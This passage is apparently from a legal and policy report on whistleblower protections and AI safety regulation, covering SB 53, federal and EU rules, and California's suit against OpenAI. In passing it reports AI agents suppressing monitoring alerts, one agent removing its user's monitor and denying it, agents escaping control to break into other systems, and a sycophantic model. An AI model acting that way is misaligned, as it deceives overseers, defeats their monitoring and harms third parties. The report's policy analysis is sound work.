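A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For safety work, such an order may matter more than damages, because an employee who still has a job can keep raising the concern. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

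The state can impose a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks SB 53's publication and reporting rules. LawAI argues that $10,000 will not deter such a company, although a lawsuit might. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, so the maximum retaliation fine is less than 2% of one engineer's annual pay.

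### Did late amendments hollow out the law?

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

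LawAI criticises much of SB 53 but also gives the best defence of it. The people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to know the most about them, so their reports should be better. Every employee can report a company for breaking its framework or misleading the public, conduct that was rarely illegal before. Employees need only a reasonable belief, so they keep their protection if they make an honest mistake.

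The defence is persuasive for reports of violations but much less so for reports of dangers, because an engineer who finds a danger in an unofficial test may well work outside the safety team. A narrow definition can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened under Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress changed the wording in 2010 to cover these employees.

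California has not made a similar correction. The history note in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) records only the original enactment. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, but it need not address the definition of "covered employee". The attorney general's annual summaries of covered employees' reports are due from the same date, and the first may give the earliest indication of whether anyone uses the law.

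### The federal bill

A federal bill would protect more people and set a lower threshold for danger. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of violations of federal law related to AI, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. LawAI considers the protection for reporting dangers the bill's most important feature, because California's general whistleblower law requires a violation. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

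| | SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Covered employees | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What counts as danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A "substantial and specific danger" to which the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Violations | SB 53 itself; section 1102.5 covers other laws | Federal law related to AI |
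| Outside recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress |
| Retaliation remedies | Damages, lawyers' fees, court orders during the case | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, lawyers' fees |
| Contracts | The company may not enter into one that blocks protected reports | Employees cannot sign away their rights, including by agreeing to arbitration |

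The bill's weak point is its wording about failing to respond, which Gitau and colleagues note is in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was adequate.

The problem is worse for covert work, because the company has had no chance to respond to a danger that nobody else there knows about. The engineer in the invented example might therefore get no protection for the first note to a manager, and gain it only on day 2, when the manager refuses in writing to act. That refusal would then be the most important document in the engineer's file. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this.

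The remedies also suit AI companies poorly. Gitau and colleagues cite data showing that equity makes up 44% to 57% of pay at Anthropic, and they call the case law on whether back pay includes unvested shares thin and contested. Suppose half of a $557,000 package is salary and back pay covers only salary. An engineer out of work for a year would get twice the salary, or $557,000, which only equals what the engineer would have earned that year. Whether the engineer recovered shares due to vest in later years would depend on the court. The bill does not address the further risk to employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

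The bill has come close to a vote several times without getting one. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast route that a single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished negotiating the defence bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

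Supporters could also pursue whistleblower protections through other legislation. A House package of more than 20 earlier proposals, introduced in April, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, contains employee protections and a three-year limit on state AI rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Outside Congress, 22 groups have signed a letter backing Grassley's bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office.

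### Federal and New York law today

Without the bill, federal law gives employees of AI developers little protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard but covers only government employees. Laws covering private-sector employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sarbanes-Oxley may help employees of a listed company if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. It could therefore help employees of Google, Meta and now Anthropic, but an engineer would have to connect the safety finding to something the company had told investors.

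New York law already provides roughly the protection that the federal bill would. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that the section covers significant harm to even one person. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. An engineer in a company's New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who ran the same test.

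### European protection for reports under the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI thinks protection for relatives would help in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025.

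Employees can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect direct disclosure to the public under similar conditions, although they write that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

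The directive protects reports of breaches, so it would not cover a danger that breaks no EU rule. It also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, so an employee could report before a launch. It mainly protects people who work in the EU, and an engineer employed in California may not be covered.

### Company policies

Some companies promise more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has let staff report breaches anonymously, and the October 2024 version added a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages people from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise goes beyond SB 53 on public statements.

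OpenAI has an anonymous hotline for raising concerns. In its *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and that it had done so after press reports about its restrictive agreements. Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, C+, ahead of OpenAI's C. The overall grade covers all of a company's safety work, so a prospective whistleblower can learn very little from it.

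The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit behind Gitau and colleagues' analysis, is campaigning for every frontier developer to publish its policy. Publication would let outsiders compare companies. It would also let an employee show a court what the company had told its staff they were free to do, even if the company later changed the policy or interpreted it narrowly.

### Why covert work is harder to protect

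All of these laws protect reporting, but few cover the work that produced the report. An employee can have an undisputed right to tell the attorney general about a finding and still lose their job for how they obtained it.

SB 53 allows the company to argue that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons", and covert work can give it such a reason. A company might discipline an employee for using computing power without permission, running an unapproved test or bypassing a review, even if that employee had reported nothing. The company's burden of proof is heavy, though. If colleagues regularly run unofficial tests without objection, it will find it hard to show that it would have dismissed the employee for running one. The safe harbour proposed earlier would make this harder still, because the company would have promised in writing not to punish unapproved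 tests.

The legal risk depends on the kind of covert work.

An engineer who runs an unassigned test on a model they already have access to is unlikely to have committed a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by using their legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. California's computer crime statute also exempts employees' unauthorised use of computing services if the use causes no injury or is worth no more than $250. Getting into a model through a colleague's account would be much riskier.

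No whistleblower law discussed here protects changing a shared system or a product. An engineer who secretly installs a filter and then reports the failures it catches may be protected for the report, but not for installing the filter. Under SB 53, a temporary court order does not stop a company from disciplining someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

Courts have disagreed about whether the law protects employees who take documents as evidence. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect an employee who searched a supervisor's desk, copied confidential papers and showed them to a colleague. But a federal court in San Diego let Charles Erhart, a bank's internal auditor, argue that whistleblower law justified taking the bank's records, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022. Auditors handle confidential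 records in their work, but an engineer on an unrelated team might not.

Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not excuse obtaining material through unlawful access. The law also does not mention dangers that break no law, or disclosures to outside evaluators.

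The federal bill would change little here because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. It also does not protect a colleague who helps the engineer make the disclosure, another gap that Gitau and colleagues want to close. The European directive offers the most protection, since a person who makes a protected report is not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

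An employee can reduce the risk by taking as little company material as possible. The employee can write down what the test found and where the company stores the records, and leave the records where they are. An investigator with legal powers can then demand them.

### The invented engineer and three recipients

The table shows which laws would protect the engineer in the invented example if the engineer had legitimate access to the model and changed nothing.

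| Law | A manager | California's attorney general | An outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, report of danger | Only if the engineer is a covered employee and reasonably fears a catastrophe | Same conditions | No |
| SB 53 and section 1102.5, report of a violation | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| New York section 740 (for staff in New York) | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger or a violation | Unclear, because California's attorney general is an out-of-state body | No |
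| Federal bill (not law) | Doubtful until the company has failed to respond | Doubtful, because the bill does not clearly include state officials | No |
| EU directive (for staff in the EU) | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | No; the report should go to an EU or national authority | No, unless the conditions for going public apply |

Telling a manager is the most ordinary step, but California law may not protect it. On day 1 the company has not released the model or published anything about it, so there is probably no violation to report. The danger provision is a poor fit too. Switching off an alert could count as evading a developer's or user's control, but the engineer would also need reason to believe that a catastrophe could follow. The engineer might be able to argue this if the alerts were part of the system the company uses to catch its own models misbehaving, but not if they only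 warned developers about slow web pages.

The engineer's legal protection improves as the company makes decisions. In the earlier version of the example, the chief executive decides on day 14 to release the model without a filter. If the company's framework promised a tested safeguard for this behaviour, or if its published report materially misdescribes the risk, the engineer may have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect the engineer for reporting this within the company, whatever their job title. Under another California law, if the company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, a court will presume retaliation unless the company rebuts that presumption.

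**Telling the attorney general.** The conditions are the same, so on day 1 the engineer would be taking a considerable risk. By day 14 a report of a violation would have a much firmer basis. The attorney general can enforce SB 53 in court but, as LawAI notes, has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but LawAI warns that it does not guarantee confidentiality. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The engineer should leave out customer data and anything about the model's design that the official does not need.

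An engineer who tells an outside evaluator about a safety concern depends entirely on the company's permission. Anthropic's terms for METR give Anthropic staff that permission, but they are only company policy. If a company later claims that an employee went beyond what it permitted, as OpenAI did about the three safety researchers it dismissed, SB 53 does not protect the conversation itself. The engineer should therefore get written permission first.

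A METR researcher who discovers that a developer has hidden bad test results is not the developer's employee, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would not cover that researcher either. They propose extending the bill to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Meanwhile, an employee who only wants a second opinion could use Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether 3 failures in 500 are worth reporting without naming the company or the model.

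## How regulators affect what reaches release decisions

AI developers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. An engineer who takes a finding to California's attorney general may prompt an investigation, but probably only after the launch. Regulators have more influence before launch through rules that make companies publish promises, report incidents by a deadline and keep records. A finding that contradicts one of those documents is harder to ignore, because whoever signs the document takes on a legal risk.

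California and the European Union already require safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Government approval before release has only been proposed. None of these rules specifies what a company must do with a test that an employee ran without being asked, so applying them to such a test takes some interpretation.

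### Safety frameworks that bind the company

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. One is how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Another is how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

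The hypothetical finding is relevant to both. If the company's framework describes how it deals with models that evade oversight, the engineer can quote the passage and ask how the release is consistent with it. A manager can easily dismiss three failures, but will want a lawyer's opinion before dismissing a question about a legal commitment.

This kind of enforcement is only as strong as what the company has promised, though. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Companies must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard for doing it well. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

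Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed this. An employee who has seen the test results can assess a release much better than an outside group, which can compare it only with what the company has published.

New York's RAISE Act follows the California model with a shorter deadline and higher fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office, DIGIT, will oversee the large developers, and that a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks. In Europe, the main document is the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*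 (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among those that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required, but the framework must cover the use of third parties |
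| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | State review of frameworks |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | A similar reporting duty | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, unless the new model is as safe as an earlier one |

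### What counts as an incident

Few informal findings will trigger incident-reporting deadlines, although these look like the quickest way to get a finding to someone in authority. Under SB 53, most categories of "critical safety incident" require actual death, injury or catastrophe. The legislature narrowed several of them in this way late in drafting. The one category that does not require such harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it appeared in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

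The invented finding would almost certainly fall outside this definition, because it came from a test and nothing suggests that the model deceived anyone. The same behaviour in ordinary work would come closer to meeting it. In October 2026, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its user's monitor and then denied it, a real deception that nobody had set up. The company is the first to judge whether that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

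SB 53 also does not define "discovering" an incident. This matters for covert work because, if one engineer's private knowledge counts, the 15-day reporting period begins before management has heard about the incident. A cautious company should therefore want to hear about unrequested findings early, though a less scrupulous one might prefer that employees not look for problems.

Suppose the invented behaviour did qualify and the engineer discovered it on Monday, day 1 of the earlier timeline. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on Thursday, day 4, when the safety lead starts the hold. California's 15-day deadline would fall on the Tuesday of the third week, working day 12, which is the planned launch date. Officials in New York would have more than a week to ask questions before the launch, but officials in California might have no time.

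The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The required contents of a report may matter more than the deadline. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must give the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. Unresolved incidents need an update at least every four weeks. Whoever writes the root-cause analysis has to ask who saw signs of trouble earlier, which leads back to ignored warnings. An honest analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would have to cover the alert OpenAI staff received in June and the emails two employees had sent to executives.

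### Confidential reports on internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will also require such summaries, and its current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These are the only reports in either state that would routinely cover a model its developer never sells.

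An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public. The final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Secrecy makes sense for a document that might describe how a model escapes monitoring, but it also prevents employees from checking whether the company left a finding out. One possible remedy would be to let staff whose work a summary covers read it before it goes to the state. This would extend the idea that the engineer should see the final wording of the release report.

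The company is also required to summarise only its assessments, and it could reasonably argue that a test one engineer ran without being assigned to isn't one of them. That argument is much weaker once the safety team has repeated the test and put the result in its own file.

The finding's best legal support is SB 53's rule against misleading statements. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not misstate how well it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An executive who has never seen the 30 failures in 5,000 runs can plausibly use that excuse, but one who received the result two days before signing will have much more trouble doing so, at least if the behaviour bears on a catastrophic risk. It therefore helps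 the engineer to get the finding to the person who signs and keep the dated receipt.

### Audits and testing before release

Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and New York's final text also leaves audits out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

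An annual audit will usually arrive after a launch. At the pace OpenAI kept during David Robinson's time there, one yearly audit would have looked back on three or four frontier models. An auditor who reads only the official file will also miss findings that were never added to it. Auditors could instead ask for a log of every safety disclosure by staff, pick some at random, and check whether each got a written answer before the release. No known law currently requires such a log.

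The EU's Code applies more directly to releases. It asks signatories to have independent evaluators test most new frontier models, and recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access before release. That is twice as long as the hold proposed earlier, and long enough for an evaluator to repeat an employee's test. The Code also requires companies to let staff openly discuss and challenge risk decisions, and to give risk staff independence, adequate resources and incentives to estimate risk correctly. These requirements are the closest current regulation comes to requiring an escalation path, though they don't specify deadlines or who must answer.

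Federal involvement remains voluntary. A US executive order of June 2026 deals with voluntary review of models, and the major developers have since signed a White House agreement on responsible development. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Under voluntary review, an informal finding will normally reach federal reviewers only if the company passes it on.

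### Three federal proposals

Three major proposals in Congress would go further, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials could block a model but would have no fixed standard to judge it by, so individual pieces of evidence, including an employee's finding, might carry more weight than usual.

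Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In theory, this would change the engineer's position the most, because a government official would help decide whether the model is released. But the official could weigh only the evidence they receive, and the company would prepare the application.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An engineer could then mention an odd result to a public official on site, much as Anthropic's staff can now talk to METR. The whistleblower rules would determine whether the law protects that conversation, so the engineer should check them first. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a bill signed this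 month would change little until mid-2028.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, using two general laws much older than SB 53. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tests models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

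California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a far higher figure, but the order to change practices is probably the bigger threat.

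The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) blames the break-in on an "internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

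Much of the evidence that OpenAI knew the risks comes from OpenAI. The state points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites the company's October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

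Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 1 October. According to the state, OpenAI sent back published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An employee's unrequested finding would be in internal notes and messages, so if that description is right, OpenAI had not yet handed over the records that would contain such findings.

OpenAI disputes much of this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told NPR that it had not stonewalled and had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also said it had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the claims, and the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

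*OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the coalition also subpoenaed OpenAI in June, covering company policies and the tendency of models to flatter users. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. This is a modest demand, but it protects notes that somebody might otherwise delete, which may include an employee's ignored warning.

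Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that California's suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over documents. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public. Discovery is also slow, so it can influence only later releases. OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring before the suit.

Employees could get information to the state sooner. When it served the subpoena, the California Attorney General's Office asked anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and it repeated the request when it sued (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Someone whose finding the company has refused to act on can now take it to an official who has asked for such information,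 within the legal limits described in the previous section.

### Whether scrutiny makes companies write less down

Lawsuits like California's give companies a reason to avoid written warnings, because a warning that nobody acted on helps prove that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to phone instead of writing, copy a lawyer into every message, or not run a test. If they do, legal scrutiny will reduce the evidence that reaches the people deciding on a release.

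Plaintiffs cite internal warnings in lawsuits against AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had suppressed such warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported that lawyers behind seven private suits claimed OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. What a company knew can also matter to a public nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

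Companies do respond to legal scrutiny by writing less. In the 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta described chats that deleted themselves after a day, staff who copied lawyers into messages to keep them privileged, and training on which words to avoid. He was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. The case concerned competition, not safety, but Google is also one of the largest AI developers, and such habits usually spread to other departments.

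A written warning about a flaw lowers a company's expected damages only if it is likely enough to lead to a fix. Suppose an unfixed flaw would cost the company L in expected damages, and m times as much if plaintiffs could prove that the company knew. If a written warning leads to a fix with probability q, the expected cost is (1 − q)mL with the warning and L without it, so the company gains from the warning only if q is above 1 − 1/m. If proof of knowledge triples the damages, the warning has to lead to a fix more than two-thirds of the time.

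But plaintiffs may prove knowledge without a memo, from testimony or system logs. If they succeed with probability k, the expected cost of silence is L(1 + k(m − 1)). With m at 3 and k at one half, silence costs 2L, and a warning is worth having if it leads to a fix more than one-third of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the fix, which favours silence, and harm to the public that never reaches a court. But it does show that written warnings are mainly a liability for companies that expect to ignore them. A rule can change the chance that someone acts on a warning, the chance that plaintiffs prove knowledge without a memo, and the extra penalty for having known.

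Record-keeping duties are the most obvious reply, but the current ones are limited. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. The EU's Code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. These rules protect records that already exist, but none would make anyone write the engineer's note.

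Requiring companies to keep the log of staff disclosures proposed above would fill the gap. New York might be the place to try it, because the RAISE Act gives the new office power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Plaintiffs would certainly ask for the log, and a company that had answered 190 of 200 findings before release would be much more willing to produce it than one that had answered 20.

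Protected reporting makes avoiding written records much less useful to a company if employees can safely tell officials what happened in meetings. Gaps in American whistleblower law weaken this effect for people outside safety teams.

**Credit for self-disclosure** is the reply that needs the most work. SB 53 scales its fines to the severity of the violation and, apart from the good-faith exception, appears to offer little to a company that reports its own violations. A number that OpenAI gave the state became one of the main allegations against it in the California suit, and another developer's lawyers might wrongly conclude that it is better not to count. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly answer that the state also accuses the company of withholding the details, so silence would not have helped much.

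A regulator could promise to reduce the penalty for an incident reported on time, and not to treat the report itself as proof of wrongdoing. It could still investigate the facts and punish recklessness. Aviation's reporting programmes already offer individuals something similar. American courts have also long barred plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. That rule doesn't cover warnings written before the accident.

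### Boeing and the rules on undue pressure

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The best-known cause is a flight-control system that pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. A smaller episode is closer to the invented example. In 2017 Boeing engineers found that an alert meant to tell pilots when two such sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. An internal review concluded that this did not affect safety, and the company postponed the repair to a software update planned for 2020.

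By Boeing's own account, its senior leaders and the FAA learned of the problem with the alert only after the first crash. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and the crashes might have happened even with a working one. Still, the company had the finding on record for more than a year, and nobody with authority over the fleet had seen it. The FAA approves every airliner design before sale, which is more power than any AI regulator has, but it still didn't learn of the problem before the crash.

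Part of the explanation is that the FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with employees' certification work, whether by harassing or threatening them or by giving them conflicting duties. Supervisors who do so can be fined personally. Employees must report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and pass credible reports to the FAA. The company can't forbid employees to talk to the FAA directly.

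The results so far are mixed. In 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had made interference and retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. It also found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. The panel studied Boeing's procedures and what employees told it, so it could not measure how many safety findings had reached the FAA that would previously have been lost.

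The criminal case against Boeing bears on the argument about written records. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and the families of the dead, over the deception of the FAA about the flight-control system. Employees' internal messages were important evidence, which a lawyer could take as proof that staff should write less, but Boeing also missed an available reduction in its penalty by not coming forward in time. Prosecutors gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure and noted that its cooperation began late.

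SB 53 forbids punishing covered employees for making a report, but unlike the 2020 Act, it doesn't ban interfering with their work. A manager who tells an engineer to drop a test, raise the threshold for failure or wait until after the launch may break no AI law. A rule modelled on the 2020 Act would make that an offence by the manager and require the company to send credible complaints to a regulator.

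Such a rule would fit awkwardly at an AI company, because its safety staff do not act for the government and have no legal duty to it. A release-approval law like the MONITOR Act could give some of them that role. But a ban that protected only designated staff would not cover the engineer in the invented example, whom the definition of a covered employee also excludes. A better rule would forbid pressure over any documented safety result that an employee has submitted for a release decision, whoever ran the test.
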